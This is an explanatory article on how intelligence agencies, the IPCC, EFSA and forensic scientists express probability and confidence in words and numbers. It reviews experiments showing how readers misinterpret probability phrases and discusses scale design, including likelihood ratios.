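Under Directive 203, an analyst's confidence may depend on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The US National Intelligence Council, which produces the American agencies' joint estimates, has published definitions. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence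 means that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that there are serious concerns about the sources.

British analysts use an evaluation tool with three headings: the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They also write a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. For the coup, this might read "low confidence, because we have one source and cannot check his access to the generals". This is more useful than the rating alone because the reader learns what to ask for next.

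The American directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader could take "we have low confidence that the government will probably fall" to mean that the government will probably survive. The approved form uses two sentences, such as "The government will probably fall this year. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one source."

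The rule followed years of confusion. The National Intelligence University, a US government institution, traced this history in a paper written in 2019 and released in 2024. The mistaken 2002 estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction gave confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then required reviews of how well reports expressed uncertainty or confidence. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the term, and agencies wrote conflicting criteria. In 2013, after senior readers complained, a deputy director ordered separate statements for the most important reports, and the 2015 directive extended the rule to everyone.

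According to the paper, stating probability and confidence in separate sentences did not end the confusion between them, partly because they depend on many of the same things. Better sources, for example, can raise the confidence rating and also change the probability. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and a confidence rating that appears in almost every report can't help readers tell the reports apart.

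The paper gives an invented example of a plausible judgement, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" with moderate confidence, and of a nonsensical one, "almost certainly will invade" with low confidence. The second is nonsensical because of the base rate, as in Jøsang's tuberculosis example. Invasions are rare, so near-certainty about one requires strong evidence. But "Sylvania almost certainly will not invade tomorrow", with low confidence, could be sensible.

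One difficulty is that a single rating covers several different things. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, propose dividing it into three:

- the reliability of the available evidence
- the range of opinion that reasonable people could hold
- how far the judgement might change in response to new information

The strength of the evidence, the extent of agreement and the potential for new information to change the judgement can vary independently. Before a fair coin is tossed, the evidence that heads has a 50% chance is excellent and everybody agrees on the figure, but the judgement will change completely once the coin lands. If an official can postpone a decision with little harm, the third factor matters most, because waiting is only worthwhile when new information could change the judgement. An official can't tell from an overall rating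 of "moderate" which of the three is the problem.

In their first experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that each of the three ideas differently influenced how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In the second, people with no experience assessing uncertainty could consistently tell the three apart when making political forecasts. So the ideas are not too abstract for analysts or readers.

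The official labels work less well. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts, in which both experts and non-experts confused probability with confidence. Changing the confidence rating mainly moved readers' estimates up or down, when it should mainly have widened or narrowed the range of probabilities they considered. The two sets of results are compatible, because readers may understand a specific reason for doubt when it is explained and still not know how to use "low confidence". This favours the British practice of adding a statement, although neither paper tested that practice directly.

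### What readers take from the words

A published key helps only if readers use it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the American key on 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. Each participant read eight sentences from real US intelligence reports, each containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's writers meant.

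Participants who saw no key gave ranges that overlapped the official bands by 32% on average. The overlap rose to 39% with a link to the key, 40% with a box that appeared when the mouse was over the word, and 66% with the band printed beside the word. Only 47% of those with the link opened the key, and they did so for about two of the eight sentences. Busy officials will probably be no more diligent about checking a key printed at the front or back of an intelligence report.

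The overlap figures understate how well readers did, because a narrow range scores low even when it lies within the correct band. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 65% to 75% is entirely inside the US band of 55% to 80% but scores only 10/25, or 40%. Best estimates are easier to interpret. 59% of them fell inside the correct band when readers had no key, and 82% did when the sentence included the band.

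Mandel and Irwin went further and tested the numerical range without the word. They showed 1,202 Canadians and Americans the NATO scale and then a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. One version was "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive", another added "60% - 90% chance" to the word, and a third gave only the range. Other participants saw "unlikely" or its range of 10% to 40%, or read about deaths instead of survival. All participants then estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind.

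| What the forecast contained | Best estimates inside the NATO band | Answers of 49% to 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Once readers had the numerical range, removing the word made no difference to how well they understood the probability. With the word alone, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. Some participants who saw only words had received a version of the scale without numbers. Their best estimates were about as accurate as those of participants who had seen the full scale, but the full scale brought people's ranges somewhat closer to the official ones.

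The effect may be smaller than it appears, for two reasons. First, the forecast was about whether "half" of the civilians would survive, which may have led people who saw no other number to answer 50%. The advantage of numbers remained after the researchers excluded everyone who answered close to 50%, though, so the word "half" is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Second, 31% of those who saw the numerical range still gave a best estimate outside it. They saw no probability word to misread, so some of the errors in every group must come from inattention or from misunderstanding the question.

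Professionals also differ in how they read the words. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart of twelve people who might belong to an insurgent group. A phrase on the line joining each person to the group described how likely membership was, and the participants circled a percentage for each person.

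| Phrase | Median answer | UK band (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 30% | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely | 70% | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 95% to below 100% |

Five of the seven medians are inside the British bands, but the other two could cause misunderstandings. Although "remote chance" is the lowest grade on the yardstick, the typical participant considered it three times as probable as "highly unlikely". The typical participant also took "realistic possibility" to mean that membership was more likely than not, whereas a British analyst would mean that it was less likely than not.

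Participants can also disagree widely even when the median answer is good. On average, the highest and lowest answers for a phrase were 64 points apart, slightly more than on Kent's board. But when the same phrase appeared twice in the chart, participants gave the same answer 84% of the time, so each person seems to have had a fairly steady meaning in mind, at least within one sitting, that differed from other people's. The participants were not native English speakers, so translation may explain some of the errors, but alliances such as NATO rely on readers like them.

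The same participants also saw charts in which darker or thicker lines replaced the words, but these did no better. Most people took a darker or thicker line to mean a higher probability, but 19% took a darker line to mean a lower one.

Some researchers have proposed fitting the key to its readers instead of training readers to follow it. Budescu, Dhami, Mandel and a colleague built such a key from the judgements of Canadian analysts and checked it with British ones, and Wintle and colleagues repeated the exercise with the public. In the simpler of their two methods, each person gives the number that best fits each phrase. The cut-point between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" is the number that people choose equally often for both.

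Fitting the scale to the probabilities people already give its phrases should reduce misreadings, but it can't remove differences between individuals, and it makes the phrases at the ends of the scale less precise. Wintle's participants gave "almost certainly" lower probabilities than the official band of 95% to 99%. A scale based on their answers would have a wider top band, and analysts would lose their only phrase for a 99% chance. The Canadian analysts gave the extreme phrases probabilities even closer to the middle of the scale.

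### What rounding to a band costs

Even a reader who knows the range of probabilities each word covers learns less than the analyst knew. Suppose evacuating an embassy would cost $7 million and would avoid a $10 million loss if a mob attacked. On cost alone, evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 70%. An American report would describe both a 56% chance and a 79% chance as "likely", so a reader given only that word can't tell whether to evacuate.

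Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true chance *q* and the forecast is *r*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The first term is unavoidable. The second is the penalty for reporting the wrong number, so replacing an accurate forecaster's *q* with the midpoint of a band raises the expected score by exactly that term. The midpoint for "likely" is 0.675. If an analyst correctly judged the probability to be 0.79, the expected score would be 0.166 with the exact number and 0.179 with the midpoint, which is 8% worse.

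Rounding worsens forecast scores proportionally more for rare events. The lowest American band is 1% to 5%, with a midpoint of 3%. If the true chance is one in a thousand, using the midpoint raises the expected score by 84%, from 0.0010 to 0.0018. More importantly, it makes the event look 30 times as likely as it is, which could badly distort a decision about a catastrophe.

This assumes that the analyst's number was right. A sceptic could argue that nobody can tell a 60% chance of a coup from a 70% one, so rounding the numbers loses no real information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this objection in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They rounded the forecasts to bands like those in the official vocabularies, then scored the original and rounded forecasts against what had happened.

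Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The result did not depend on extreme probabilities, on questions about the near future or on a particular scoring rule. It is strong evidence that precision in political forecasts is not always an illusion. But the tournament asked questions with clear deadlines and outcomes, and its participants routinely gave numerical forecasts and received scores for them. An analyst who has never had feedback may not be able to make such fine distinctions, and many intelligence questions have no clear outcome to score.

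By contrast, a former US analyst writing in The Cipher Brief, in *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, proposes replacing the seven American bands with four broader ones, including "possible" for 30% to 50%. He has written and edited thousands of assessments and says only a tiny percentage used the official framework. Colleagues argued over whether an event was "likely" or "very likely" when, in his view, the customer only needed to hear that it was likely.

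His evidence about what analysts do matters because a scale that they ignore can't help readers. But analysts may still be able to use seven bands. Wintle and colleagues cite studies in which forecasters of similar events could distinguish nine to twelve numerical categories. Fewer bands would reduce argument but also accuracy, and nobody has yet measured whether analysts would use the four-band scale more often.

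### The arguments for numbers and for words

One argument for using numbers is that readers misinterpret probability words. If Kent's board had written "a 65% chance" in the 1951 estimate, its members would have discovered their disagreement before the report went out, and the State Department would not have had to ask what the estimate meant. The experiments on ordinary readers support the claim that putting numbers in the text reduces misunderstanding.

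Numbers also let people check forecasts against how often the events happened. They cannot do this with a phrase like "serious possibility", which has no set numerical range. Words with published ranges allow a rougher check. For example, between 55% and 80% of the events that American analysts call "likely" should happen. This check works only if analysts follow the published ranges and someone keeps records of the forecasts and outcomes.

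National security officials appear to need that feedback. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied nearly 2,000 of them. More than 60,000 judgements by officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners pointed to overconfidence, as The Japan Times reported in *Decision maker be careful of loudest voices* (2025). This supports scholars who had argued that such officials are overconfident over those who had argued that their professional culture makes them too cautious. Friedman could establish this only because the officials had put numbers on their uncertainty. Friedman also turned the exercise into training, which military colleges added to their core courses, according to Olson's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

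Defenders of words answer that a number can convey more certainty than the evidence supports. The UK government defends its yardstick on the grounds that most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, so a reader might treat "55%" as more exact than it is. An official who sees 55% one month and 60% the next may look for a change in events when the analyst has only reconsidered. Stopping to choose a percentage could also seem artificial in fast-moving work, where the best advice may be given by telephone.

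*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the claim that precise numbers mislead decision-makers, which researchers had rarely done before. In its survey experiments, national security professionals who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more interested in gathering further information. Defenders of words had feared the opposite. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate, so numbers may be less safe for untrained writers than for readers.

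The objection about false precision is also weaker against ranges. "A 55% to 75% chance" is as precise as the British "likely", and Mandel and Irwin's participants understood a range without an accompanying word. Another compromise is to use tenths. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)" from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first because the numbers might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to using them and paid more attention to their own judgements. This was one unit, and the account comes from the man who promoted the change.

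In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began a pilot that put percentages in two of its main series of reports, according to an article published by the CIA. Letters beside the percentages showed the analyst's confidence in the sources, so the agency was separating probability from the quality of the evidence decades before Directive 203. It later discontinued the pilot.

Many writers prefer words, which matters because they have to use the scale, but this preference is less widespread than its defenders suggest. The analysts in Irwin and Mandel's study were about equally divided between words and numbers, and most of the non-experts preferred numbers. Most people in both groups found numbers more informative. *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?* found that people used words more for gaps in their own knowledge and numbers more for frequencies, but this difference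 shrank greatly when the researchers held the precision of the uncertainty constant. Words may therefore appeal to writers largely because they are vague. That vagueness is reasonable when the writer's knowledge is also vague, but it also suits writers who don't want their judgements checked.

Probability words can also imply a recommendation. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports an experiment in which verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the reverse. "There is some chance that the rescue will succeed" encourages an official to try, while "it is doubtful that the rescue will succeed" encourages caution, even if the writer has 30% in mind both times. This is a problem for intelligence analysts because Directive 203 forbids them to advocate a policy.

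Collins and Mandel also tested whether numbers protect a forecaster's reputation better than words, as some earlier research had suggested. For low-probability forecasts, numbers protected it better when the event happened, but words did when it didn't. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. An analyst making a low-probability forecast therefore can't know in advance which format will better protect their credibility.

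## Likelihood and confidence terms in the IPCC's climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, reviews the state of climate science for governments every few years. Thousands of scientists volunteer to write its public reports, and many people who never read them hear the main findings in the news. The scientists also attach two labels to their findings. Likelihood expresses how probable a finding is, and confidence rates the basis for it, much as it does in intelligence reports. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines both terms.

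### From evidence and agreement to confidence

IPCC authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually strongest when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion. The authors also rate the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high.

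There is no formula for this step. Confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement, but two teams with the same pair of ratings may choose different levels. The instructions cover six of the nine possible pairs:

| Agreement and evidence | What the authors report |
|---|---|
| High agreement and robust evidence | Confidence or a probability |
| High agreement or robust evidence, but not both | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise the two ratings |
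| Low agreement and limited evidence | The two ratings only |

Authors have to use their own judgement for the other three pairs, which are medium agreement with medium evidence, medium agreement with limited evidence, and low agreement with medium evidence.

The same confidence level can describe very different situations. Suppose the only three studies of one glacier all predict a rapid retreat, while thirty good studies of another contradict each other. A team could reasonably have "medium confidence" in a rapid retreat of either one. The obvious next step would be to do more fieldwork on the first glacier and to find out why the studies of the second disagree. Readers of the summary see only "medium confidence", but they can look up the difference in the chapter, where authors must explain their ratings in what the IPCC calls a traceable account.

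Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. Earlier authors could reasonably interpret it that way, because the IPCC's 2005 guidance defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), one aim of the revision was to distinguish the different measures more clearly.

In the 2010 guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that members of a group write down their own assessments before they start discussing the group's rating, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.

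### The likelihood scale

The likelihood scale has seven standard terms and three extra ones that authors may use when appropriate.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (extra) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (extra) | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
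| Extremely unlikely (extra) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Unlike the bands in the American and British intelligence scales, most of these overlap. "Likely" means at least 66%, so everything that is "very likely" or "virtually certain" is also "likely". Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) traces how the IPCC's best-known finding, that humans are causing global warming, went from "likely" in 2001 to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. Under the 2010 definitions, a 97% probability fits all three phrases. Most readers would still take "likely" to mean less than "very likely", because a writer who could use the stronger phrase normally would.

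The overlap is useful when authors can show that a probability is at least 66% but have no upper limit for it. With separate bands, calling the outcome "likely" would also commit them to a probability below 90%.

Authors often apply the terms to a range of outcomes. If a report gave a "likely" sea-level rise of 0.4 to 0.8 metres, the chance of a rise outside that range could be as high as 34%. The term does not indicate how much of that chance lies above 0.8 metres, which is what an engineer designing a flood barrier most needs to know. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore encourage authors to describe the extremes too. When there is enough information, they prefer a full probability distribution, or a probability range such as 90–95%, to any of the terms.

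How much the authors know about a quantity determines which label they may use:

| What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood or hard to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of change but not its size | Confidence if possible |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible |
| A range | Likelihood of the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
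| The probability of an event or range | Likelihood, normally with high or very high confidence |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, normally with high or very high confidence |

IPCC authors must not use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. They should report the evidence and level of agreement instead.

Authors who give a likelihood don't have to state their confidence if it is high or very high. "Likely" with no confidence term therefore implies at least high confidence, which readers who don't know the rule can easily miss.

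The IPCC designed the scales for its fifth assessment report and had not updated them by the time of *Confident, likely, or both* (2020), a study of three special reports published after that assessment. The sixth assessment, in 2021, introduced the phrase "low likelihood" and used it more often than "unlikely". To prepare for the seventh, IPCC (2025) proposed two workshops on how to synthesise and represent knowledge, which would make recommendations before the authors first met. The team writing the physical science report met in Tanzania in November 2026, after outside experts had reviewed its first draft (Davies, *IPCC Lead Author Meeting 3*, 2026). Governments have still not agreed when to publish the main reports, and in December they put off the discussion again (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

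### What readers think the terms mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the terms on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the 2007 report. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" each appeared in three sentences, and "more likely than not" appeared in one. The researchers had changed the phrase in four sentences so that the first four terms appeared equally often. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's authors meant.

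One group had no key, and another could open the official key at any time by clicking a button. The remaining participants saw a numerical range beside the phrase in every sentence, either the official range or a narrower one within it. The table shows how many best estimates were outside the official range for the two most extreme phrases.

| Phrase | No key | Table available | Range in the sentence |
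|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 75% | 58% | 53% |
| Very unlikely | 79% | 67% | 60% |

The key helped, but most readers still misinterpreted these phrases even when they could see the range. Moving the range into the sentence brought gains of 5 and 7 points, which are too small to be reliable with groups of 67 and 91 people. Budescu and colleagues reported a clearer improvement, with 41% of all estimates outside the bands instead of 53%, but they compared the sentence groups with everyone else, including the people who had no key.

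Readers mostly erred towards the middle of the scale. Among those who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median estimate for "very likely" was 86%, just below the official minimum of 90%. Their median for "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely" and far above the official maximum of 10%. Among readers who saw numbers in the sentences, the median for "very unlikely" was 17%.

The wording of the sentences may have been part of the problem, although Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase. A hurried reader could easily lose track of the negatives in one sentence, which described it as very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent.

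Averages can make the drift look larger than it is for most readers. If 80% of readers take "very likely" to mean 90% and the other 20% misread the sentence and answer 20%, the mean is 76%, although most readers understood the phrase. Estimates of a high probability have much more room to be too low than too high. This may be one reason why Mother Jones reported a mean of only 62% for "very likely" from Budescu's research, when the median in 2009 was 86%. The mean for "very unlikely" was 41%. A few careless readers can't explain the whole drift, though, because three-quarters of readers without a key put "very likely" outside its band.

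Budescu's group repeated the experiment in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans and found that people's interpretations departed from the IPCC's definitions in the same way. Interpretations also varied with people's ideology and their views on climate change, which the smaller study had not clearly shown. Putting numbers beside the words helped regardless of those views.

The largest version followed in 2014, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes how nearly 11,000 people read eight IPCC sentences. The researchers randomly assigned them either to read the sentences as published, with the official table, or to see the numerical range beside each phrase. Because the comparison group had the table, this study is a much better test of where to put the numbers than the 2009 experiment.

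People in every sample read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. In one sentence about heat waves, most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham, Budescu's university. Printing each phrase's numerical range in the sentence doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme phrases. It also helped readers distinguish the phrases and brought interpretations in different languages closer together.

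Putting the number in the sentence works better than a table, probably in part because many readers don't look up the definitions. Fewer than half of Wintle's participants opened a key when they had a link to it. People who read about the reports in the news may not see the definitions at all. The IPCC put them in a footnote to its 2013 summary, and journalists can leave out a footnote more easily than a number inside the sentence they quote. Mother Jones found that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* added the probability to their stories about the "extremely likely" human influence, while an ABC News report didn't.

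Budescu also wants to change the bands. His group asked Americans what the phrases meant in everyday use and calculated new boundaries between the bands from their answers. When the researchers applied these to British and Australian readings of the IPCC sentences, about 40% of the readings fell within the new bands, compared with 26% for the official ones. Some of that gain occurs simply because the new bands for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider. As with the intelligence scales fitted to their readers, the phrases at the ends of the scale become less precise.

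His other proposal avoids this by letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allows. If "likely" normally meant 60% to 85%, they could write "likely (65%–75%)" for a well-studied outcome. The 2009 experiment suggests that readers would notice. People who saw narrow ranges gave narrower estimates, and 39% of their estimated ranges were entirely within the official ranges, compared with 22% for people who saw the official ranges.

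All these studies tested volunteers or the general public. Government officials, for whom the IPCC writes its summaries, have more practice with the terms and may interpret them differently.

### Severity, base rates and the direction of a phrase

Even readers who know the official bands bring their own expectations to a sentence, and these depend partly on how bad the event would be. Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag (2003) compared forecasts of two equally probable events, a hurricane and snow flurries. According to Budescu and colleagues' summary, writers and readers understood probability words differently, and their understanding varied with the severity of the event.

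In ordinary speech, people use stronger probability words for dangerous events, and listeners learn to discount them. IPCC authors choose their words from a table, however severe the event, but readers may still discount them. Patt and Schrag suspected that the public would therefore underestimate the IPCC's probabilities. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that severity can affect how people read the terms.

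How people interpret a probability phrase also depends on the event's base rate. Thomas Wallsten, Samuel Fillenbaum and James Cox (1986) found that people gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. A "good chance" of snow suggests a higher probability in January than in October.

"Likely" in an IPCC report gives the authors' final probability, after they have considered how common such events are. Combining a forecast with a base rate is often sensible, but a reader who does so here can count the same information twice. Suppose a reader treats "likely" as evidence that is three times as probable if the event will happen as if it won't. A reader who starts at 50% ends up at 75%, and one who starts at 10% ends up at 25%. Someone who accepts the authors' judgement should end up at 66% or more from either starting point. The influence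 of readers' views about climate change in the 2012 experiment may have a similar cause.

The third influence, the direction of the wording, hardly changes the number readers assign to a phrase. "Unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that an event won't happen, and "a small chance" to the possibility that it will. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared phrases like these in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one experiment, 481 British residents put "unlikely" at 24% on average and "there is a small possibility" at 19%.

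People drew very different conclusions from the two phrases, despite the similar numbers. When completing a sentence about a flood, 97% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason why the area would stay dry, compared with 20% of those who saw "a small possibility". Participants also imagined a scientist using one of the phrases about rising temperatures in a televised discussion. When the phrase was "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the other experts, compared with 22% when it was "a small possibility".

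In another experiment, 802 people read a statement from the IPCC about the chance that global warming will reach 3 °C. The researchers asked them how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with it, and whether it made them think more about the warming happening or not happening.

| Wording | Scientists expected to agree | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 42 | 34% |
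| There is a small probability | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

A key can't fix this, because readers already have roughly the right number in mind. Replacing the word with a numerical range helps, since the range had much the same effect as "a small probability". The direction of the phrase may also affect what people do. In an earlier study that Juanchich and colleagues cite, players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability".

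Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases that point towards the event for risks that the evidence supports. That makes sense for floods and landslides, where people need to prepare for something that probably won't happen. "Unlikely" is better when the writer wants readers to dismiss a claim, such as the idea that current climate change is natural.

The findings about scientific agreement are less general than those about attention. "Unlikely" lowered perceived agreement about temperature under low emissions, but had no clear effect under high emissions. Many participants expected more warming than the low-emission forecast, so they may have assumed that other scientists would reject the statement as they did. The wording did not affect concern about climate change in the experiment with 802 participants, but in a later one with 873, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

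### The case against the confidence scale

Critics doubt that IPCC authors keep confidence and likelihood separate. *Confident, likely, or both* describes complaints that authors applied the framework inconsistently in the fifth assessment, and that the differences between its scales are still unclear. It also reports a large increase in the use of confidence terms, which continued in the special reports. Experts also disagree on how many scales there are. *Confident, likely, or both* counts three, treating the ratings of evidence and agreement as a separate scale, while the book chapter *Uncertainty* (2022) counts two.

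The IPCC's rules are partly responsible for the overlap between likelihood and confidence terms. Strong evidence raises confidence and also allows authors to state a likelihood. The rules then let them omit "high confidence", so one sentence may contain "likely" and the next "high confidence", and a reader may think both terms come from the same scale. There is also no rule for combining the two terms into a single probability, so a reader who learns that a drought is "likely" with "medium confidence" must decide whether to plan for a 66% chance or a lower one.

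Readers may also confuse likelihood with confidence, as readers of intelligence reports did. "Low confidence that storms will become more frequent" could sound like a prediction that they won't, although it may only mean that there are few studies. The IPCC tells authors to reserve low and very low confidence for matters of major concern and to explain carefully why they are presenting such findings. This protects readers from weak claims, but it also means they see few examples of the lower confidence levels.

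The best defence of the scale is that much of climate science does not produce probabilities. A team may have good reason to think that a fishery will shrink but no way to calculate the probability. If the IPCC accepted only likelihoods, the team would have to invent a number or leave out the finding. The requirement for strong evidence also discourages authors from attaching "very likely" to a guess.

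This is a convincing argument for reporting the quality of the evidence, but not for reducing it to one word. "Limited evidence, high agreement" is almost as short as "medium confidence" and shows the reader what is missing. The IPCC allows authors to use these ratings of evidence and agreement, but mainly when they can't assign a confidence level. Printing them beside the confidence level would keep information that the level alone leaves out. British intelligence analysts do something similar when they add a statement explaining their rating.

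### The European Food Safety Authority's version

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, adapted the IPCC's likelihood scale in its 2018 guidance on uncertainty. It mainly removed the overlaps between the scale's probability ranges.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–95% |
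| Likely | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Almost impossible | 0–1% |

A reader can now conclude from "likely" that the probability is at most 90%. An assessor who knows only that the probability is above 66% has to give the range in numbers, because the range from 66% to 100% is split among four terms.

EFSA also restricts how assessors use qualitative words. It wants them to express their overall uncertainty as a probability or a range of probabilities, so that words accompany the numbers rather than replace them. If assessors can't give any probability, they should call the result inconclusive. If they can quantify most but not all sources of uncertainty, they should describe the rest without words such as "unlikely" or "negligible", which would imply that someone had judged their size. An assessor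 might write that no data exist on how a pesticide affects infants, and that the stated probability assumes they react as adults do.

These rules separate ignorance from a middling probability more strictly than the IPCC's do, but they require assessors to put numbers on judgements that an IPCC author could report as "medium confidence". EFSA also kept the IPCC's negative words for the lower half of the scale, so Juanchich and colleagues' criticism of "unlikely" applies to both organisations.

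## Verbal scales for the strength of forensic evidence

In a climate report, "likely" describes how probable a claim is given everything the authors know. When a forensic scientist tells a court that a DNA match gives "strong support" to the prosecution's account, the phrase describes only how far that finding should change the court's view. The scientist leaves it to the judge or jury, who hear the other evidence, to decide what happened.

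### The likelihood ratio

To measure the strength of a finding, the scientist compares two propositions, usually one from the prosecution and one from the defence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the first proposition is true, divided by its probability if the alternative is true:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

E is the finding, H₁ and H₂ are the propositions, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose that blood at the scene of a burglary yields a partial DNA profile shared by one person in 2,000, and that the suspect has this profile. The probability of a match is 1 if the blood is the suspect's and 1/2,000 if it came from an unknown, unrelated person, so the likelihood ratio is 2,000. A ratio of 1 would mean that the finding supported neither proposition over the other, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it supported the alternative.

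The reader combines the ratio with the odds from everything else in the case:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If 100,001 people in the area could have left the blood and nothing else points to the suspect, the prior odds are 1 to 100,000. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio of 2,000 gives posterior odds of 1 to 50, or a probability of about 2%. The probability is low despite the strong evidence because around 50 other local people would also match. If other evidence had already narrowed the possible sources to the suspect and ten others, all equally likely, the same match would raise the probability from 9% to 99.5%.

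Someone who took 2,000 to 1 as the odds that the blood was the suspect's would put the probability at 99.95% in both cases. This mistake is the prosecutor's fallacy, which statisticians also call transposing the conditional.

### The European scale

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) wants its member laboratories to evaluate findings with likelihood ratios. The *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) includes an example of a verbal scale with two alternative wordings.

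| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition | The findings are... if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None for either | No help |
| 2–10 | Weak | Slightly more probable |
| 10–100 | Moderate | More probable |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | Much more probable |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong | Far more probable |
| 1,000,000 and above | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable |

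Most bands cover one power of ten, but "very strong" covers two, so two "very strong" findings can differ by a factor of up to 100. When the likelihood ratio is below 1, the scientist swaps the propositions, so a ratio of 1/500 becomes 500 and is reported as "moderately strong" support for the alternative. ENFSI tells scientists to work out the ratio first, choose the phrase that matches it and indicate the ratio's order of magnitude in the report. It also notes that ratios of 999 and 1,001 are practically the same, although they fall in different bands.

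### Who chooses the cut-points

The cut-points on these scales are conventions. *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory* (Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues, 2016) traces the first forensic scale to a 1987 proposal by Ian Evett, who drew on a statistics book from 1939. ENFSI lets each laboratory choose its own terms and bands, but objects to using different scales for different kinds of evidence within a laboratory. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 is equally strong whether it comes from glass or DNA.

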